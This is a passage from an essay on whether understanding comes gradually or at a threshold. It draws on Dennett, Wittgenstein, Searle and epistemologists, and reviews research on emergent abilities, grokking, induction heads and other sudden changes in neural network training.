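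Dennett then builds understanding back up from such steps. He says a computer's processor doesn't really understand addition but "sorta" understands it, because it reliably adds when a program calls for it. An operating system sorta understands that it is correcting errors, and a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. At each level, the designer can rely on the parts below to do their jobs well enough. He thinks the parts eventually become good enough to combine into something that deserves to be called comprehending, though no principled line marks where this happens.

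Dennett says the same about people. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", just as he sorta understands E = mc². She may know that her father works in a hospital and gives people medicine, but not that he had to pass exams or that he is still a doctor on holiday. She understands the sentence better as she learns these things, and picking any one moment as the start of her understanding would be arbitrary.

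Dennett's model for this is the origin of species. Before there were mammals there were sorta mammals, and the demand for a sharp line leads to an absurd argument, which *Rings and Bridges* (2006) quotes from his book *Freedom Evolves*:

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. There have been only finitely many mammals.
3. But one mammal would require an infinite line of mammal mothers, so there have never been any mammals.

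Mammals exist, so the argument is wrong somewhere. If we trace a mammal's ancestors back far enough, we reach animals that clearly weren't mammals, although no mother along the way differed much from her young. The first premise seems true only because we can't say where it fails.

The comparison makes a blurred boundary plausible, but it leaves the bottom of Dennett's scale unclear. "Sorta" suggests that the processor has a little understanding, yet Dennett also says that Turing removed the last traces of understanding and left only mechanical actions. Both claims can be true if "sorta" means that a part does its job well enough for the next level to rely on it. The simplest parts could then have no understanding, just as the molecules in a living cell aren't alive.

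Dennett's later writing supports this reading. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, quotes Dennett's rule that we shouldn't attribute comprehension to an animal if competence alone explains what it does. By that rule, a processor comprehends nothing. In 2012 Dennett wrote that robots hadn't reached real understanding but were getting closer. *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of his 2017 book, reported that he doubted computers would soon develop genuine comprehension, because they lacked autonomy and social practices.

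Clatterbuck is not convinced that a series of small improvements explains the differences between minds. Charles Darwin thought that better memory, attention and association could lead from the minds of fish to those of people. But humans build cities and chimpanzees don't, although the two lineages separated only about six million years ago. If small improvements were enough, it is hard to see why no other species acquired them.

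Dennett describes four kinds of creature. Some act only on instinct, and others learn by trial and error. A third kind can try out an action in an internal model before risking it, and people can also think about their models and choose between them. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admits he had said little about how one kind could evolve into the next. He suggests rats are an intermediate case. A rat can learn to avoid a food by its smell after a single bad experience. This is much faster than ordinary trial and error, but the rat is easy to trick because it relies on the smell and not on a model of what made it ill.

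So Dennett believes in plateaus as well as small steps. He also thinks that a child uses words before she understands them, though people tend to assume the reverse. She comes to understand them slowly, he thinks, by using them, noticing that she is using them, and adjusting her use to other people's. If he is right, it isn't odd for a system to start by producing words it doesn't understand. But producing more of them may not be enough for understanding, since the child also has the autonomy and social practices that he thought computers lacked.

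### The first word a pupil reads

Wittgenstein gives a different reason to doubt that there is a first moment of understanding. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines a teacher training pupils to read aloud. Early on, a pupil looks at a written word and happens to make roughly the right sound. An onlooker says that he is reading, but the teacher calls it an accident. The pupil gets more and more words right, until the teacher says that he can now read.

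Wittgenstein asks which was the first word the pupil read, and answers that the question makes no sense here. We could give it a sense by definition, for example by saying that the first word he read is the one that begins his first run of 50 correct words. But a pupil who gets nine words in ten right will probably manage ten in a row long before he manages 50, so the answer would depend on the number we chose.

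This seems to be because "he can read" describes how the pupil responds to words in general. Similarly, a woman can become a regular at a café without becoming one on any particular visit.

Wittgenstein contrasts the pupil with a machine that turns marks into sounds, as a player piano does. We could say the machine began to read once someone had wired certain parts together, and we could then identify the first word it read. He considers the objection that we could find the pupil's first word too, if we knew enough about his brain to see when the right connection formed. He replies that we are only assuming there must be such a connection, because this kind of explanation appeals to us.

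A neural network has something in common with both examples. Researchers can look inside it, as they can with the player piano, and they have found parts of trained networks that do particular jobs. But training connects these parts by adjusting many weights at once, not by adding a wire, so there may be no step at which someone could say the connection was in place.

Extending Wittgenstein's point about reading to understanding takes a further argument, because he explicitly doesn't count understanding what one reads as part of reading. The comparison works if understanding a word is an ability shown on many occasions, but not if it is an experience. Wittgenstein accepts that if "reading" meant a certain feeling, a pupil could say at which word he first had it, and a philosopher who thinks understanding requires experience could say the same of understanding.

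Wittgenstein also recognized that people sometimes understand things suddenly. In one of his examples, a man watches someone write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and tries to work out the rule. The formula n² + n − 1 occurs to him, and he says that he can go on. For Wittgenstein, this is made true by the circumstances, such as the man having learned algebra and used formulas like this before, and not by his experience at that moment. His sudden understanding therefore depends on abilities that took him years to acquire.

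Some philosophers hold that thinkers differ in kind from other animals, but that a child becomes a thinker gradually. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, discusses John McDowell's claim that human beings are born mere animals and become thinkers mainly by learning a language. On such views, a child first learns to conform to correct usage without having reasons for it, then understands more and more, and finally masters the practice. This is compatible with both Sellars's view that the difference is one of kind and Wittgenstein's view that there is no first word.

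### Broader, deeper and more accurate

Philosophers who study knowledge have tried to say what it is to understand a subject better. In Catherine Elgin's example, a first-year student, her teaching assistant and a professor of military history can all understand an Athenian military victory to some extent. The professor's understanding is broader, because she can fit the victory into a wider history, and deeper, because she knows more of the details and how they are connected. She is also a better judge of which facts matter.

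Elgin thinks understanding can also vary in accuracy. A child who believes that people descended from apes is wrong if "apes" means the apes alive today, with whom we share an ancestor. But she understands human evolution better than someone who thinks people descended from butterflies. By this standard, a learner can understand something even when one of her central beliefs about it is false.

Jonathan Kvanvig disagrees. He allows a few false beliefs at the edges of someone's understanding, but he requires the central ones to be true. On his view, understanding can have degrees only once the central beliefs are true, so the child with the mistaken belief about apes wouldn't understand human evolution at all until she corrected it.

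Kareem Khalifa argues that to understand at all why something happened, a person must believe an explanation that is at least roughly true. The person understands more as they grasp more of the relevant explanations and how those explanations relate, and as their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge.

Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Suppose an elm has died because beetles carried a fungus to it and the tree could no longer move water to its leaves. Someone who understands why it died can follow another person's explanation and repeat it in her own words. She can also work out from the cause that the tree would die, and reason similarly about a slightly different case, such as an elm the beetles never reached. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, or have all of them but use them unreliably.

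These accounts give good reason to think that understanding comes in degrees. But they mostly compare people who already have plenty of concepts, so they explain less about how anyone gets from no understanding to some. For example, Khalifa's minimum for understanding requires a belief, and Davidson would deny that a creature could have any beliefs until it had many.

### Four speakers and an elm

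Lyre argues that a machine's connection with the meanings of its words, or grounding, comes in degrees along several dimensions. Functional grounding concerns the role a word plays in the system's reasoning and behaviour. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community of speakers, and causal grounding comes from contact with the things the words stand for. He thinks that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and only indirect causal grounding.

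Kim also separates understanding into dimensions, but different ones. The *structural* dimension is how well a system's internal states mirror how things in the world are related. *Self-modelling* is the system's access to its own internal states, and the *phenomenal* dimension is subjective experience. Kim concludes that understanding isn't a single quantity, and that we should ask how far a system has each of these.

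The structural dimension can be put as a formula. If f matches things in the world with states of the system, the system captures their structure to the extent that

R_Z(f(a), f(b)) ≈ R_W(a, b)

for any two things *a* and *b*. Here R_W measures how closely the things are related, and R_Z measures how similar the system's states for them are. If elms are more like beeches than like whales, then the system's state for elms should be closer to its state for beeches.

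Kim's evidence that models do this is indirect. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as models get larger and better, those trained on text and those trained on pictures arrange things more similarly. Kim argues that the best explanation is that the world shapes both kinds of model. Gröger and colleagues later found that part of the similarity came from the models' size, but that text and picture models still matched in which concepts were near neighbours.

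The entries below show how four speakers would score on the word "elm": a toddler with an elm in her garden, a botanist, a person blind from birth who has handled elms and read about them, and a model trained only on text. The model's first three entries follow Lyre, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Dimension | Toddler | Botanist | Person blind from birth | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
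| Functional | slight | very high | high | decent |
| Social | growing | very high | high | weak |
| Causal | direct, one tree | direct, many trees | direct, by touch | indirect, through text |
| Structural | slight | very high | high | fairly high |
| Self-modelling | slight | high | high | limited |
| Phenomenal | rich | rich | rich, without sight | unknown |

The botanist does at least as well as the toddler on every row, so she understands "elm" better whatever weight each row gets. The blind person does better than the toddler on most rows and lacks only the knowledge of what elms look like. Few people would say the toddler understands the word better just because she can see.

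It is much harder to compare the toddler with the model. Suppose we score only contact with elms and knowledge of how elms connect with other things, each out of ten. The toddler gets 6 for contact and 1 for connections, while the model gets 2 and 7. If contact counts for a share *w* of the total, their scores are

toddler: 6w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 5w

model: 2w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 5w

The model scores higher than the toddler if contact counts for less than 60% of the total, and lower if it counts for more. We couldn't work out what the share should be by learning more about either of them. Someone with a botany question will care mostly about connections, while someone who wants a friend to fetch an elm leaf from the garden will care about contact. It may be best to say that each understands something about elms that the other doesn't, and that there is no answer to which understands "elm" better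 overall.

We also assumed that the scores should be added. If we multiplied them instead, a zero on any one dimension would make the total zero. People who think understanding requires experience treat the phenomenal dimension this way, so they can accept every other score in the table and still give the model a total of zero. Dividing understanding into dimensions therefore doesn't by itself refute the threshold view.

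Some of the dimensions may not belong to understanding. A botanist with little insight into her own mind could still understand elms very well, so it is unclear why self-modelling should count. Kim's scores for the Chinese room raise another problem. The room gets a high score for experience and almost nothing for structure or self-modelling, but the experience belongs to the man, and it is an experience of matching shapes, not of understanding Chinese. If he worked from a trained network's weights, as in the updated version of the room, the structure would be in the books and the experience in him. We would have to decide whose understanding we were measuring before combining the scores.

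### What small steps can show

A large network may go through hundreds of thousands of training steps, each of which changes its weights only slightly. It seems unlikely that any one of them could turn a network that understands nothing into one that understands. This can look like proof that understanding comes by degrees, but the reasoning resembles the *sorites*, an ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap:

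1. A network with random weights understands nothing.
2. If a network understands nothing, one more training step won't make it understand.
3. So no amount of training will produce a network that understands.

The argument also works in reverse. If a trained network understands, and undoing one training step won't remove its understanding, then the network already understood when its weights were random. The same reasoning would show that a man can never go bald by losing one hair at a time. Because this reasoning can support opposite conclusions, we shouldn't rely on it for either.

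The small steps suggest that the boundary of understanding is blurred, but a property can have a blurred boundary and still be entirely absent from some things. Some of our distant ancestors were borderline mammals, but an oyster isn't a mammal to any degree. Similarly, a network could begin training with no understanding at all and come to understand things without there being a first step at which it did.

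A small change in the cause can also have a large effect. If we cool a glass of water from 1°C to −1°C by a hundredth of a degree at a time, all 200 steps are the same size, but the water can freeze along the way. Evolution may have taken large steps too. Clatterbuck gives the example of organisms that had evolved separately combining to form the first complex cell. So small changes to a network's weights don't guarantee small changes in what it understands.

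The graded view therefore also needs the premise that understanding consists of abilities a learner can have one without another. Dennett accepts something like this, since he said in a Big Think interview that comprehension is an effect of many competences and not their source. Hills's list makes the premise plausible, because many students can follow an explanation but can't give one. Language models also have some abilities without others that usually accompany them in people. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme that it couldn't use.

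For understanding to come by degrees, the abilities involved must be separable, and each must also count for something without the rest. A bicycle can be taken apart, but a wheel isn't a bicycle to a small degree. Sellars and Davidson think of concepts in roughly this way, which is why they deny that anyone could have just one. Defenders of the graded view think understanding is more like physical fitness, since someone with strong legs and weak lungs is fitter than someone whose legs and lungs are both weak.

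One way to choose between these comparisons is to imagine a botanist who develops dementia. She first forgets how the disease spreads between elms, and later she can't tell an elm from a beech. Eventually she knows only that an elm is a tree, and in the end she forgets that too. For most of this time, it seems right to say that she still understands something about elms, though less than she did. At the final stage, she seems to understand nothing about them. Lyre also accepts that there can be such cases, since he says that grounding is greatly reduced or absent in people with severe dementia and in newborns.

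This example supports the fitness comparison, but it isn't decisive. Until near the end, the botanist still has thousands of other concepts, and her remaining beliefs about elms depend on them. A defender of the threshold view can say that she understands a little about elms only because she still understands a great deal about other things. To answer this, we would need a case of a creature with a few of the abilities and very little else. Young children and partly trained networks are the obvious candidates, but people disagree about whether they understand anything.

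### Clear cases of none

Searle anticipated the appeal to degrees in his 1980 paper. Critics had told him that understanding has degrees, levels and kinds, and that sometimes it is up to us whether to say that someone understands. He answered, "of course, of course," but said that none of this affected his argument. His French and German were weaker than his English, but he understood no Chinese at all. His argument needed only clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence, and he thought his car and adding machine clearly understood nothing.

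Searle is right that a scale can have a zero, but he gives two different kinds of example. He understands no Chinese, yet he would understand a little if he learned ten characters. His car, he says, isn't "in that line of business", so it isn't on the scale at all, and improving its engine wouldn't bring it closer to understanding Chinese. He puts computers with the car. If they belong there, a better program would make no difference, and evidence that models can do more and more would be irrelevant.

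The adding machine is a clear case because almost everyone agrees that it understands nothing. People disagree about chatbots, so Searle can't add them to his list of clear cases. He has to rely on the Chinese room instead, which depends on his answer to the systems reply. The point about degrees neither strengthens nor weakens his argument there.

Thermostats are a problem for Searle's opponents because, if there is no principled line above which understanding begins, it can seem that a thermostat must understand temperature a little. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, accepted that even machines as simple as thermostats could be said to have beliefs. Searle thought a theory with this consequence must be false. In his view, we say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that an automatic door knows when to open, only because we make tools for our own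 purposes and speak of them as though they shared those purposes.

Defenders of the graded view don't have to follow McCarthy. If understanding consists of abilities like those on Hills's list, a thermostat has no understanding, because it has none of those abilities. It can't give a reason for turning on the heating or work out that an open window is making the room cold. Its one rule explains everything it does, so it has no comprehension by Dennett's own standard for attributing it.

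Dennett thought that small additions could make a thermostat a better candidate for having beliefs. He imagined giving it eyes to notice people shivering and ears to hear them say they were cold. It could also learn some geography and conclude that if it was in Winnipeg in December, the weather was probably cold. Little about the original thermostat is specific to heating a house, because it would work just as well connected to a different machine. With each addition, fewer other uses would fit what it does. Dennett thought that at some point we would be describing real beliefs, and that it would be a mistake to look for the exact point.

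Searle would say, as he did of the robot, that the additions supply only more symbols, and that position is consistent. But the additions let the thermostat connect cold with winter, windows and shivering people, and such connections make up much of what the botanist knows about elms that the toddler doesn't. Searle would have to hold that these connections add to understanding in people, who already have some, but add none in a machine.

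## Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually during training

Until researchers agree on what understanding is, they can't tell when a network acquires it, but they can tell when it acquires particular abilities. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. If they do, then a small change to a network, or a moderate increase in its size, can greatly change what it can do, though understanding could still be a matter of degree.

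### Abilities that only large models had

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from those models. On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models.

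In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, did better than guessing once it was scaled to 540 billion weights.

These results come from separate networks of very different sizes that had all finished training. The next-largest PaLM had 62 billion weights, and a model with 200 billion might have scored in between.

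### Ten steps in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that strict scoring creates many of these jumps. As in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors add up when every step has to be right. For an answer with ten steps, if a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at the others more likely, the numbers are:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of mistakes |
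|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

This also explains why a small model can seem to lack an ability completely. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 such problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Performance on longer answers jumped suddenly between model sizes when they gave credit only for perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. When they tested the models on many more questions, even the smallest models got the whole answer right more often than chance would predict.

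Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 gets no credit, and a model that gives it 0.51 gets full credit. The *Brier score* is instead (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of the right option, so it falls only from 0.26 to 0.24 between these two models. LaMDA's Brier scores didn't jump on tasks where its multiple-choice results did.

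More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, were found using multiple-choice scoring or scoring that required an exact match. This doesn't mean that 92% of the jumps would disappear with smoother scoring, or that the other 8% are real. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only the models whose outputs they could obtain.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of their tasks, even among small models that scored no better than chance, the larger ones gave the right answers more probability. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because it doesn't explain why a model's individual steps become better than chance.

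A smoother score isn't always better. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit that is off by one, so a score based on the distance between digits treats them as equally good, even though 22 is wrong by 1 and 11 is wrong by 10. Partial credit can also mislead about understanding, since a pupil who gets most of the digits right may know the method and make slips, or may have no method and guess well.

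In one BIG-Bench task, a model has to find a chess move that gives checkmate. Success appeared suddenly, and only in large models, but smaller models had been getting steadily better at suggesting legal moves, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) note in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. A player has to be able to make legal moves before she can give checkmate, so the steady progress may have made the sudden success possible.

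### The same training, repeated

Smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called a *seed*, and researchers usually train only one network of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

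At many sizes, the networks did either well or badly, with few in between. The share that did well rose gradually as the networks got larger. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 70% and 95% at four sizes. A researcher who trains one network of each size will most likely see two failures followed by two successes, and may think the ability begins at the third size.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each network by the largest penalty it received on any token of the answer, which can vary continuously. The networks still formed two groups, so strict scoring didn't cause the split. Networks that could handle the longer numbers first appeared, quite abruptly, at three layers, but most networks succeeded only at larger sizes.

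Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a rule of English grammar. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would give "Can the dog that swim will bark?" They trained networks on questions where both rules gave the same result, along with other sentences that hinted at one rule or the other. They then tested the networks on sentences where the rules disagreed. Most of the six-layer networks got every question right, and some got every question wrong because they had learned something other than the correct rule. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, which looked like a partial grasp of the rule, because they followed neither rule consistently.

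Zhao and colleagues say that for abilities like these, "each model firmly either *knows* or *does not know* a given concept". That claim seems too strong for another of their experiments. They erased the last part of the language model Qwen2.5 and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to reply in the required format. We can learn little from such a jump about whether a model understands law or history.

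### Grokking

The small network that learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours is the best-understood example of an ability that appears suddenly during a single training run. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training sums right but did badly on the test sums. After about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training sums, it abruptly began to get nearly all the test sums right too.

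Because Nanda and colleagues knew that the finished network added by combining angles on circles of five different speeds, they could look for that method earlier in training. They did this in two ways. They removed the circles' contribution from the network's output and checked how much worse it did on the training sums, which shows how much it relied on the circles. They also kept only the circles' contribution and checked how well the network did without anything else. These measurements divide training into three stages:

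1. *Memorisation*, up to epoch 1,400. The network learned the answers to its training sums, and removing the circles' contribution made no difference.
2. *Circuit formation*, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The network relied more and more on the circles for its training sums, but its performance on new sums stayed flat.
3. *Cleanup*, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The network lost its memorised answers, and its performance on new sums leapt.

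The general method grew steadily for 8,000 epochs, but most of that growth had no visible effect on test results. Presumably the memorised part of the network still contributed to every output, and on new sums its useless contribution outweighed the right answer.

The network lost its memorised answers because of *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so that weights stay large only if they reduce the network's errors enough. The circles can produce the same answers as the memorised table with smaller weights, so weight decay favours them. Networks that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or anything similar didn't grok. When the researchers provided enough training sums, the delay disappeared, and the network improved on the training sums and new sums together.

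*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of models, describes Varma and colleagues' 2023 explanation of grokking, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. If this is right, training a network further on too few examples should make it "ungrok", or go back to memorising, and Varma and colleagues found that it does.

The review also points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could see the circles growing only because they already knew what to look for, and they couldn't have predicted when the leap would come. The network they studied was tiny and had only one task, so although other sudden abilities may have a similar gradual history that nobody has found, it isn't safe to assume they all do.

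### Copying what came next

If "Vernon Dursley" appears in a text and "Vernon" appears again later, a language model can make a good guess at the next word by copying the word that followed "Vernon" the first time. Models do this with *induction heads*, which are parts of the attention mechanism. One part of the network marks each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked with "Vernon". At the second "Vernon", an induction head searches for a word with that mark, finds "Dursley", and raises the model's predicted probability that it comes next.

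*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form during a brief period of training in which models also become much better at using earlier parts of a passage. The change didn't coincide with any planned adjustment to the training procedure, and it also occurred with different training text. During this period, a model tested on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book got worse at predicting what followed a repeated word when the continuation differed from the earlier one. We would expect this mistake from a model that had just learned to copy.

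In a simpler experiment, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes two-layer networks whose accuracy reached 99.99% as the induction heads formed. At that point, cutting the direct connection between the first layer's attention heads and the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although earlier in training that connection had reduced the networks' errors. The networks therefore seem to have used a cruder method before their accuracy jumped and later stopped using it.

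One likely reason for the abruptness is that the parts of the mechanism are of little use separately. If the marks on the words are faint, improving the search for them hardly reduces the network's errors, so training hardly improves the search. Making the marks clearer helps just as little if the search is poor. Once both work a little, each makes improvements to the other more valuable, and they quickly get better together. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified network the wait before the mechanism appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

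Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar changes in Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. In one task, a model saw a sequence and then the same sequence again without its last item, which it had to supply. Every model at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times.

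Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, so the result didn't depend on a pass mark. The probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. They put the attention patterns from the copy saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it, changing nothing else. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy had done worse mostly because it lacked those patterns.

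The copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks sudden could have been gradual over a few hundred steps, though that would still be quick in a run of 143,000. The experiment also helps explain jumps between models of different sizes. Larger models tended to learn each task earlier, so when training ends, a larger model may have made its jump while a smaller one has not.

### Learning grammar

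Chen and colleagues found an abrupt change in BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, attending to "builds" and "ugly" helps BERT predict the hidden word "nests", because both are grammatically connected to it. Chen and colleagues measured how well BERT's attention matched the grammatical connections in newspaper articles. They also tested its grammar by giving it pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checking which it assigned a higher probability.

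In every run, BERT's errors fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this period, its attention abruptly began to follow grammatical connections. Soon afterwards, its grammar began to improve sharply. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause them.

To find out whether the grammar depended on the attention, they changed what the network trained to minimise:

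new penalty = prediction penalty + λS

Here S measures how strongly the network attends to grammatically connected words. A positive λ discourages this attention, and a negative λ encourages it. When λ was positive throughout training, BERT never developed its ability with difficult grammar. This is good evidence that the ability depends on this attention, although a network that can't attend to the most relevant words might do badly for other reasons too.

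Encouraging the attention pattern from the start helped BERT early on but made it worse later. Discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model for a while, apparently because the network had more chance to learn other useful patterns first. So a sudden improvement can have a downside if the new method displaces something else the network might have learned.

### Many small jumps

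A language model's average error usually falls smoothly, which may seem odd if individual abilities appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains this by supposing that a network learns a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*. The network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. If it learns a thousand equally useful quanta at different times, each adds only a thousandth of the total improvement, so the error curve looks smooth.

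In their theory, the quanta aren't equally useful. If we rank them from most to least often needed, the *k*th is needed in proportion to

k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. A network that learns them in order will have learned the first *n* and will still make avoidable errors whenever it needs one of the rest. Adding up how often that happens gives

avoidable error ∝ n^−α

With α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in the number of quanta cuts the avoidable error to about 40% of its previous level. The error falls smoothly, even though the model acquires each quantum all at once.

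Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a network trained on 500 small tasks. In each task, the network was given a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular places held an odd number of ones. Some tasks came up much more often than others. The network learned each task abruptly, starting with the common ones, but its average error fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens, the error fell sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on several quanta, as a person's height depends on many genes. That could be true, but we could explain any smooth curve this way by supposing enough quanta. We would also expect smooth curves if each skill improved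 gradually, so they don't favour either view.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how average error falls as models get larger, but error usually falls faster during training than it predicts. Researchers still use the theory, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a rule from it for how a model's performance depends on its size and the amount of text available.

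### Enough links

Separate skills don't explain how learning many small facts could suddenly produce something more general. Lubana and colleagues explain this with *percolation*, a process that physicists study in which isolated clusters join up. Suppose a model has read that men walk, that men can be stoic, and that lawyers walk. It can link lawyers to men through walking, and men to being stoic, so it can accept "stoic lawyer" without having seen the phrase. If all it has read about telephones is that they ring, nothing links lawyers with ringing.

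Each fact adds a link between a thing and a property. At first the links form many small clusters. As more arrive at random, the clusters merge, and past a certain point one of them rapidly takes in a large share of all the things and properties. With E things and K properties, this happens at about

√(EK)

links, out of EK possible ones. For 100 things and 400 properties, the threshold is about 200 links out of 40,000, or half of one per cent. A model that knew a little more than that could work out a great many combinations it had never read.

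Lubana and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. It began producing grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. After about 1,000, it quickly went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to almost always doing so. Soon afterwards it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences, because it could now use what it had learned about sentence structure.

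The language model took much longer to learn which descriptions suit which things. Its score stayed low for thousands of steps, then climbed to between 30% and 35%. Memorising the combinations in its training text could have given it at most 20%, so it had also inferred combinations that weren't in the text. When Lubana and colleagues added more properties to the language, the climb began later, as the percolation model predicts.

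This result is the closest of these to what Sellars described, because links that arrive one at a time produce a connected system fairly suddenly. It also fits the view that understanding has a threshold and comes in degrees after it, because the main cluster starts small and grows. But a model with only three links can already get from lawyers to being stoic, so some connected knowledge exists before the threshold, though much less. Sellars would also want to know whether the model could treat one fact as a reason to believe another, and the links concern only which words go together.

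### Children's first words

Many toddlers seem to learn words slowly at first and then much faster, usually in their second year, a change psychologists call the *vocabulary spurt*. Some have attributed it to a change in how children think, such as a new ability to sort things into categories or the discovery that words refer to things. But when Ganger and Brent fitted curves to the vocabularies of 38 children, they found a clear spurt in only about a fifth of them.

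*Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) showed that a spurt doesn't require any such change. In its simulation, a child hears many words over the same period, and each word has a difficulty score. The higher the score, the more often she has to hear the word before she learns it, as Science News' *Calculating the Word Spurt* explains. A few words, like "mommy", are very easy, and many more are of medium difficulty. The simulated child learned 1,481 words in the first 2,600 time steps and another 3,966 in the next 600. Her rate of learning rose more than elevenfold, although she learned in the same way throughout.

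McMurray concluded that a vocabulary spurt must occur whenever a child learns many words at the same time and few of them are easy. Toddlers may still discover that words refer to things, but a spurt is poor evidence that they have, because it would occur without that discovery.

The simulated child and the network in the quantization model both learn many separate items, each of which they either have or lack. The network's average error falls smoothly while the child's vocabulary shoots up, because the two cases differ in how many items are easy and how much each one counts towards the total. We therefore can't tell from a graph of the total whether a learner acquires each item suddenly, or whether the learning process has changed.

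### When did the network understand addition?

The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock is a useful case for relating these findings to understanding, because Nanda and colleagues could measure what it was doing at each stage. If understanding addition means getting new sums right, the network came to understand it fairly suddenly, some time after epoch 9,400. If it means having a general method, as in Beckmann and Queloz's account of principled understanding, the network's understanding had been growing since epoch 1,400, though for most of that time no test of new sums would have revealed it.

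Searle would say that the network never understood anything. Davidson would have agreed, on the grounds that it had no beliefs. Both could accept the measurements of when the network acquired an ability and a mechanism. To use those measurements to say when understanding began, we have to decide which ability or mechanism understanding requires, and whether having it is enough.

The measurements can still count against particular arguments. Grokking shows that a score can rise suddenly without anything new having just formed in the network. BERT's sudden improvement in grammar is a problem for the argument that abilities must arrive gradually because each training step is small. A defender of the threshold view could also make a prediction by naming a mechanism that a network must have before it understands anything. Researchers could then check whether that mechanism forms as abruptly during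 training as an induction head or as slowly as the circles.
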